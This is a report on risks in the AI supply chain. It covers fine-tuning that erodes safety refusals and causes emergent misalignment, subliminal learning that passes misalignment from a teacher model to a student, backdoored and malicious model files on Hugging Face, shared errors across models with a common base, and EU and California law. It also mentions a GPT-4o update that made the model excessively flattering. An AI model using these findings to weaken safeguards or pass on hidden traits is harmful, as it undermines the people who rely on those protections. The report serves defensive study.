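One precaution is to screen the training data, which OpenAI was already doing in 2023. Qi and colleagues tried three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful requests and the answers to them. The tools flagged 4 to 17 percent of the requests and 17 to 27 percent of the answers, while a judge based on GPT-4 flagged them all. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can pass every toxicity filter and still weaken refusals.

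*DataShield* proposes that developers instead look for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's safeguards. Guo and colleagues tested two earlier selection methods on Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on 100 random examples, the model complied with 76.2 percent of harmful requests. With the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, it complied with 52.7 or 66.7 percent, depending on the method, which was still far above the original 6.2 percent.

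Screening should work better against emergent misalignment, because it usually comes from bad data that a careful reviewer can recognize. In OpenAI's mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. But Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with only 5 percent insecure code when they asked for answers as Python strings. The "toxic persona" feature also became more active at 5 percent, so a provider that monitors such features could get an early warning. Screening also requires someone to read the customer's data, which a hospital or law firm may not allow.

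Mixing examples of refusals into the training data takes little effort and helps somewhat. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Adding 250 safety examples to the dataset lowered the rate to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1 percent.

Guo and colleagues got much better results by adding the safety examples in a separate round of training after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up. But a model that refused everything would also have zero compliance, so a developer should check that it still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Dubiński and colleagues found lasting misalignment after a similar repair,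 which is another reason to test in several contexts.

A developer can also limit how fine-tuning changes the weights. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA and with ASAM, a method that favors weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 6.2 percent of harmful requests and scored 68.6 percent on MMLU.

| Method | Harmful compliance, 100 examples | Harmful compliance, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
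|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |

LoRA is the best choice here and costs less than full fine-tuning, but its protection weakens as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. The protection weakened less on Qwen2.5 7B, where compliance was 9.1 percent after 5,000 examples. But LoRA doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein used it for their open-weight models, as did Domingues and colleagues.

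Stopping training early is a promising defense against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had nearly mastered the task before their behavior elsewhere got worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of its task by step 8 of 40 and was still aligned. Across the affected runs, the last safe copy had learned an average of 93 percent of the task, though only 75 percent in one run. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller steps removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of its task performance.

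None of these measures is reliable enough to replace a new safety test before release. The developer should give the base model and the derived model the same questions, since a score for the derived model alone doesn't show what fine-tuning changed. Some questions should look like the training data, such as prompts in the format of Fennick's clinic notes. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because automated judges make mistakes like the one with single letters.

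The test should also cover more than one kind of behavior. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on Betley's eight questions, averaged over their models, even though discrimination had increased. Their own test has 3,202 items and uses ten answers to each open-ended one, for a total of at most 32,020 answers. At an assumed 500 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, generating them would cost about $240. Scoring the answers and testing the base model would add to that, but even a small startup could afford it for each new version.

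### What survives a download

A provider that runs fine-tuning as a service can require all of these protections. It can reject a dataset, add safety examples to every customer's data, limit the size of the training steps and refuse to serve a model that fails its tests.

A provider that publishes its weights can't require any of this in practice. Only the trained refusals come with the download, and anyone who fine-tunes the model can weaken them by accident or remove them on purpose. Qi and colleagues suggest that licenses could require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but acknowledge that this would be difficult to monitor and enforce. They also suggest that makers of training software include safety examples by default. That would help careless developers, who could turn the setting off but might have no reason to. Safeguards that resist fine-tuning would be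 a better solution, but they remain a research goal.

But a careful developer has more options with downloaded weights than with a hosted service. It can save copies of the model throughout training, choose exactly which weights to change, and inspect internal features such as the toxic persona. It can also use SafeLoRA, which compares the model's weights before and after its original safety training and adjusts the LoRA changes to preserve the difference.

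These options are less useful to a company that downloads a model somebody else has already fine-tuned, because it can't screen the data or stop the training early. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) addresses companies in this position, which must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model without full records of how its supplier trained it. Such a company can still test the model against the original base, if it knows which base was used, and run a short round of safety training if the results are worse.

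## Flaws and errors shared by products with the same base model

A flaw in a base model can turn up in every product that companies build on it, so it is harder to contain than a flaw that fine-tuning introduces into one derived model. The 2021 Stanford report on foundation models argued that homogenization "provides strong leverage towards many tasks but also creates single points of failure".

The computer scientist Steinhardt, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, agreed and thought the report should have gone further. He argued that homogenization also creates inertia. Base models are trained on enormous datasets that are hard to change, and even their known biases had gone unfixed. He estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. By the time a flaw is obvious,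 too many products may depend on the model for anyone to start over.

Switching models seems easier for companies than Steinhardt feared, judging by DoorDash's estimate that it could replace Chinese models almost immediately in most uses. But switching helps only if the new model doesn't have the same flaw.

### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure they called outcome homogenization. It is the observed rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

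$$H = \frac{\Pr(F_1 = 1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } F_k = 1)}{\Pr(F_1 = 1) \times \dots \times \Pr(F_k = 1)}$$

Here F_i is 1 if system i fails the person and 0 if it doesn't. An H of 1 means shared failures are as common as they would be by chance.

Suppose three employers use AI products to screen job applicants, and each product wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified people. If the errors are independent, all three products reject the same qualified person 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. If the products share a base model and all their errors come from it, the rate is 10 percent, so H, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate under independence, is 100. The actual rate will usually be between these two. If a flaw in the base model makes all three products reject the same 2 percent of qualified people, and the rest of their errors are independent, H is already about 20.

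| | Each product fails | All three fail | H | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 0.1% | 1 | 27.1% |
| A fifth of each product's errors shared | 10% | 2.1% | 20.5 | 24.1% |
| All errors shared | 10% | 10% | 100 | 10% |

In this example, sharing a base model doesn't change the total number of errors, but it concentrates them on fewer people, who then have no working alternative. This seriously harms a job applicant who needs only one employer to say yes, but it matters much less when one person uses three unrelated products.

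H is also hard to compare between settings, because its maximum depends on how often the products fail. For three products, H can reach 10,000 if each fails 1 percent of the time, but only 4 if each fails half the time.

### Testing shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues first tested shared training data. Using credit and census records, they trained a separate simple classifier for each task, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained the classifiers either all on the same people's records or each on records of different people from the same source. Sharing records generally made the classifiers fail the same people more often, but the error rates were nearly identical, so checking only each classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

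Sharing a foundation model had a less consistent effect. The team used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to build classifiers that detected earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. Classifiers trained from scratch on those photos had more homogeneous failures than any built on CLIP. The researchers suspect that training from scratch taught the classifiers the quirks of one photo collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this. A shared base can therefore reduce shared failures if the alternative is for everyone to train on the same small dataset.

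The team also adapted the language model RoBERTa to four text tasks. The datasets had no individuals in common, so the team compared failures by gender rather than by person. Failures were most homogeneous when the team left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. Changing 0.08 percent of its weights reduced the effect about as much as changing all of them. A developer therefore can't estimate how many of a base model's weaknesses remain from the number of weights changed. Both models were small and are now very old, so the experiments are weak evidence of how strong the effect is today.

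Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the idea to real decisions. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used hiring software from the vendor pymetrics. Its models score how applicants play online games and aren't foundation models.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so independent decisions would have left about 3 percent of those people without a recommendation. H, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, is therefore roughly 3. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which didn't all rely on one vendor. The share of fictitious applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close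 to what independent decisions would produce.

Pymetrics's models may not fully explain why some applicants were rejected everywhere they applied. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so every employer's model scored the same performance, and one poor performance could affect every application. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done well in the jobs. When they had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Most of the people rejected everywhere had not applied widely enough, though they had no way of knowing that.

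### Errors shared across companies

Using models from different companies should help if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
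|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models' agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same basic design. These effects are smaller than the gap between the observed agreement and the agreement expected from random guessing. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

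Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, though, because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and human students would also tend to choose the same ones. A mistake in the answer key can also make two models look wrong together when both are right. Models with the same design don't always share a base model, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 stood out from the other pairs of models. Both missed about 22 percent of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Comparisons like this could help outsiders look for a base model that a company hasn't disclosed, though the match doesn't prove a common origin.

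The team also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model and the same job description, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter. Using different models left far fewer applicants without an interview in this simulation, but the models' rankings were still far from independent.

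Employers can lose from a shared model too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one firm. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, for instance, no other firm is likely to notice them. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a single model was also the worst choice for employers. But employers did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models had more errors in common than a random selection, because accuracy mattered more than variety.

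Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied companies' habit of asking several models to check an answer and taking a vote. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth this many independent ones:

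$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Multiplying their individual error rates, which ranged from 28 to 36 percent, gives an expected count of 0.04, so H is about 1,300. Some of those errors may be defensible, because Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. But even the models' unanimous answers were wrong 9 percent of the time, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

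The most recent test is Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They used 15 open-weight models from five families and measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, that rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the team read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent when the team read the activity another way. The formula helps explain why. If both models are wrong 20 percent of the time, that drop in correlation cuts shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both error rates fall to 15 percent,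 shared errors fall to 6.8 percent. A company choosing a second model to check the first should therefore usually care more about the second model's accuracy than about who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. A developer asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses a shared error when both models answer yes to the wrong claim and no to the right one.

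In other studies, how often models fail together varies with the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, but that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction, and that models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

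*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this measure exaggerates the similarity. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors.

For ordinary mistakes, then, a shared base seems to add only modestly to an overlap that exists anyway. Hidden traits are different.

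### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any response that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 percent of the time afterward.

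A teacher model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code passed some of its misalignment to a student model trained on numbers the teacher generated. This happened even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

A short calculation shows why the base matters. Let both models start from the weights θ, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a grid of numbers describing how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

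$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{T} J \Delta$$

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models started with different weights, a weight at the same position would have a different function in each model, and the argument would fail.

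The proof covers only one small training step, and lists of numbers are an artificial kind of training data. We don't know how strongly traits pass through the mixed data that companies normally use. But the result shows that filtering can miss a trait, because no reviewer could find the preference for owls in the numbers. If a startup uses one descendant of Kimi K2.5 to write training examples for another, the first model could pass on a hidden trait even if every example is harmless. A provenance record should therefore name the models that generated the training data as well as the base model.

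### What retraining removed from DeepSeek's models

Retraining can remove an inherited flaw, at least on the surface. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, avoided many questions about Chinese politics or answered them with the Chinese government's position. A month later, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer such questions, and reported that the censorship was gone.

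Can Rager and colleagues later searched for forbidden topics in a 70-billion-weight version of Perplexity's model. The full model performed well, but a compressed copy, which stored each weight less precisely to save memory, again refused requests in line with the Chinese government's positions. The retraining had apparently not removed all of the old behavior. A company that tests the full model and then ships a compressed one could easily miss these refusals.

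DeepSeek-R1 also had a security problem that tests of its political answers wouldn't reveal. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of the code the model wrote under ordinary conditions was vulnerable, rising to about 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Perplexity's tests covered political questions, so they don't show whether its retraining also fixed the security problem. A developer would have to test for each flaw separately.

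### Flagged models on Hugging Face

The file that contains a model can also be dangerous. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that automated scans by the security company Protect AI had flagged. The scans look for three kinds of threat: files that can run hidden code when software opens them, models with a backdoor in their structure that changes their output in response to a particular input, and models that perform unsafe operations while they run.

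Malicious model files often use pickle, a Python format that can store instructions along with data. Opening a pickle file can run those instructions, so an attacker could steal a developer's passwords before the model is used. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by not storing executable code.

The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of every flagged model. They used tags on Hugging Face to find models derived from the flagged ones, and searched the code of apps on Hugging Face Spaces, where developers publish working demonstrations.

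| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | How far they spread |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Derived models | 136 | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Apps on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 apps |

About 22 percent of the flagged models had at least one reference on GitHub, while fewer than 1 percent had a known derived model. The flagged models therefore reached products mainly through ordinary software that calls a model by name. Users included well-established projects such as Spark NLP, a language-processing library, and Activepieces, a tool for automating office work. Both refer to the same flagged model, a small classifier that labels text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub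 projects and 82 apps.

These figures measure exposure, and the number of actual attacks could be far lower. A scanner can flag a file that contains no attack, and a program can name a model without ever loading it. The most-referenced model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. On the other hand, the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name while it runs.

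To see how developers use these models, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. None of the recurring patterns they found included checking where the model came from or whether its file had changed. When a program contained a condition, it usually controlled something practical, such as whether to download the model again.

The study also identified 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported danger. In 272 of them, the loading function had no protection against unsafe files, and in another 261 the developer had left out or switched off an available protection. These counts probably overstate the risk, because PyTorch, one of the main libraries involved, has blocked most hidden code by default since a 2025 release, and the study counted calls that relied on the default. Projects that still use older versions don't have that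 protection.

Derived models don't automatically inherit a dangerous file, because fine-tuning software writes a new one. The developer who opens the original file is at risk, but later users are at risk only if the new file is also unsafe. A backdoor in the model's structure is more likely to carry over. Scans had flagged 43 of the 419 derived models, or about 10 percent, but at least some of the others had never been scanned.

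### How a repair reaches products

The best argument for sharing a base is that one repair can protect everybody. This has happened in ordinary software. When PyTorch's maintainers introduced the new default, every project that updated became safer without rewriting its own code. Nguyen and colleagues found that many AI libraries rely on the same few functions to download and open models, so further protections in those functions would reach a large part of the industry.

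A shared base can also make a rare flaw easier to find. Suppose the flaw appears once in ten million conversations, and 1,000 products each have 1,000 conversations a day. If all the products use one base, somebody will run into the flaw about every ten days. If the products are spread evenly over ten bases, each with its own flaw, each flaw will appear about every 100 days, and ten companies will each have to make a repair. In either situation, a provider that notices the first case and fixes it quickly will limit the harm. The shared base is much worse if nobody recognizes the problem, or if an attacker learns what triggers it and uses it against all the products on the same day.

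Repairs and new flaws both reach users fastest through hosted models. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering in ChatGPT. The company began reversing the update three days later and finished in about a day. Users received both the flaw and the repair without installing anything.

Businesses that build on a hosted model often don't get repairs so quickly. Many providers offer both a name that always points to the newest version and a dated version that doesn't change. Fennick, the invented veterinary startup, would have good reason to choose the dated version, because an unexpected change could affect how the model writes doses. It would then keep the old flaw until it had tested and adopted the new version. The provider could protect Fennick sooner with a filter outside the model, which can cover both old and new versions.

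| How a product gets its model | What has to happen before a repair takes effect |
|---|---|
| Hosted, always the newest version | The provider updates the model |
| Hosted, a fixed version | The developer tests the new version and switches to it |
| Hosted, with the developer's own fine-tuning | The developer fine-tunes the new version and tests it again |
| Software that downloads the latest file by name | The maker replaces the file and the software downloads it again |
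| A saved copy of the weights | The developer learns of the flaw and replaces the copy |
| A model derived from the flawed base | Its developer retrains or repairs it, and then its users update |

Software that downloads an open-weight model by name receives the maker's repairs almost automatically, but if an attacker takes over the maker's account, the same software will download the attacker's file. Hugging Face therefore recommends that developers specify an exact version, which blocks both unwelcome changes and repairs. A developer that follows this advice needs another way to learn about flaws. Warnings on a model's page won't reach a company that downloaded the model a year ago, or one that doesn't know which base its model came from.

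Derived models can be slow to change. Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models fine-tuned from the text classifier that Spark NLP and Activepieces refer to. Together they had 11,925 downloads, but only four of the models had moved to the safer file format. Hugging Face already has the tags that link these models to the original, so it could warn their owners whenever a scan flags the original. It would still miss derived models whose owners left out the tag.

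## How EU and California law decide who counts as a model's developer

A company that further trains someone else's model may have to document the result, test it for dangerous abilities and report accidents, or it may have none of these duties. Under both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, this depends largely on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but the two laws have different rules for counting them. Cursor's Composer 2 is probably above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

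### What model makers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and the company responsible for it the "provider". The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even if the company is based outside the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify. Offering a model through an API or building it into an app counts as putting it on the market.

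*Article 53*, the European Commission's online copy of the current law, requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that plan to build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

The information for other companies matters most to a downstream developer like Fennick, the invented veterinary startup. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, license and usage policy, parameter count, maximum input and output sizes, and the type and origin of its training data. Article 53 adds that the information must give developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But the annex has no entry for safety test results, so a provider could fill in every item without mentioning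 that the model's refusals weaken in long conversations. The provider can also withhold trade secrets. If OpenAI gave Fennick too little information, Fennick could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Fennick's clinics have no right to the documents, because they only use the finished product.

Makers of open-weight models can skip the documentation for authorities and developers if the license is free and open source, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. In the European Commission's view, such a license can require credit for the maker and include reasonable bans on dangerous uses, but it can't require companies above a certain number of users to get an additional license. Kimi K3's license probably doesn't qualify, since large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Kimi K2.5's license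 is a closer case because it only requires large companies to display the model's name.

The Act treats a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to open-weight models too, although protecting public weights from theft makes little sense. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards.

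All these duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a recall, or fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

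### High-risk products and the 2026 delay

The Act has separate rules for finished products, which it calls AI systems. It classifies some uses as high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services. If a startup sells a general-purpose chatbot to employers as a tool for ranking job applicants, the startup becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. It would also become the provider if it put its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modified one.

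The chatbot's maker then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the startup comply. Since a 2026 amendment, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A downstream developer would learn much more from a list of known failures than from most of Annex XII. However, the maker owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and makers have an obvious reason to add it.

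That exception doesn't cover another duty in the same article. The startup and any company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the startup needs to comply. Makers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. This duty seems hard to apply to a downloaded model, because Moonshot doesn't know everyone who downloads Kimi, and its public license promises them no assistance.

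The 2026 amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27. Its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds fines for companies that fail to cooperate or to make the written agreement, but it postpones both duties along with most other rules for high-risk systems. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Even in 2028, a talking bear would probably count as high-risk only if an AI failure could endanger health or safety and the toy needed an outside safety assessment.

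White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems. The duties for makers of general-purpose models remain in force. Until late 2027, the Act therefore regulates base models much more than the products companies build on them.

The Omnibus also divides supervision according to who made the model. The AI Office supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. If a company builds on someone else's model, a national authority generally supervises the product while the AI Office supervises the model. For a toy like Kumma, no single authority would be responsible for investigating both the model and the toymaker's design.

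### The one-third rule

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners as a separate group from model providers and from the companies that build and use products. The Act doesn't specify how much a fine-tuner has to change a model before it becomes a provider itself. In its guidelines, the European Commission sets the line at a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" and offers a simple indicator. A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider if

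$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{orig}}$$

where C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig is the compute used to train the original.

A company that doesn't know and can't estimate C_orig uses a third of a legal threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

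A company that changes a model enough to count as its developer usually takes on limited duties. It has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it used to make them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company has to test the modified model, manage its risks and report incidents.

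A customer that fine-tunes a model through an API may not count as the one modifying it. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, and OpenAI would control the weights of Fennick's model. Even if Fennick did count as the modifier, its few hundred examples would be far below the threshold.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission also plans to revise the guidelines as the technology and market change. Its FAQ still gives the one-third figure, and its page on Article 53, which includes the Omnibus changes, still links to the guidelines.

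### Applying the rule to Composer 2

By Cursor's figure, its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the base model's training, which is about nine times the threshold for counting as a provider.

For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. It isn't clear whether that includes all the compute that reinforcement learning uses to generate attempts at tasks. But even if eight-ninths of Cursor's training compute didn't count, the rest would still equal a third of the compute used to train the original model. If Cursor's figure is roughly right and the company offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is almost certainly the model's provider there.

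Whether Composer 2 also has systemic risk depends on the total number of operations. The Commission accepts a common approximation:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so 32 billion is the right value for P. Moonshot has reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then using about 15 trillion more to make K2.5, which puts D at 30.5 trillion. The base model's compute was then about

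$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (30.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{24}$$

| | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2, at three times the base | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2 in total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 in total, if the base is 15 percent | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

This estimate leaves out Moonshot's post-training and assumes that Cursor measured the base model's compute in the same way. Composer 2 would fall below 10²⁵ only if the estimate were more than twice the true figure. The choice of P matters far more, because using all 1.04 trillion parameters would give an estimate of 1.9 × 10²⁶ for Kimi K2.5 alone, 32 times too high.

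Composer 2 probably crosses the threshold for systemic risk even though its base model doesn't. When a company starts from existing weights, the Commission adds the compute used to train those weights to the new model's total. Cursor would then have had to notify the Commission, assess the risks of the whole model and report serious incidents.

Cursor could try to avoid the duties for systemic risk by showing that Composer 2 isn't among the most advanced models. That seems a better argument than claiming that a coding model isn't general-purpose, because the Commission counts code as text and Composer 2 started from a model with broad abilities. Even if the argument succeeded, Cursor would still have to provide documentation for its own changes.

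The bank that started using Composer 2 on launch day would have gained little from these rules, because Annex XII information goes to companies that build a model into their own products, and the bank was using Cursor's product.

### Harvey's Tenet and the fallback

The fallback thresholds may matter for Tenet, Harvey's legal model, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed the training data of its base, Kimi K3. Harvey could estimate its own compute with the Commission's method for hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. Harvey's run took about 216,000 GPU-hours. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is an assumption, the total was

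$$216{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{23}$$

If Kimi K3 has systemic risk, this amount of training is less than a quarter of the fallback threshold, so Harvey isn't a provider. If it doesn't, the threshold is a hundred times lower, and Harvey is a provider because its training is 23 times the threshold. The fallback can therefore impose duties on a company that modifies a less advanced model while exempting one that does the same amount of training on a more advanced model.

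Harvey can probably avoid this odd result by making even a rough estimate of the original model's compute. Harvey's training compute would exceed a third of the original's only if Moonshot had used less than about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K3. That is well under half the estimate for the much smaller Kimi K2.5, so Harvey is very unlikely to be a provider.

### How California counts later training

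California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers "frontier models", foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has no one-third rule. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

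California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). "Large" frontier developers must also write, follow and publish a safety framework (California Legislature, *SB 53*). A developer is large if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, according to the policy site PolicyRisk. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

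The law targets much larger harms than most in this report's cases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, catastrophic risks include a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, or causing at least $1 billion in damage. A toy bear that explains how to light a match would be outside the law's scope, whatever model the toymaker used.

A company can count as a model's developer under one law but not the other. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations retraining a base model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train.

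| | Composer 2 (estimated) | The invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Later training | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
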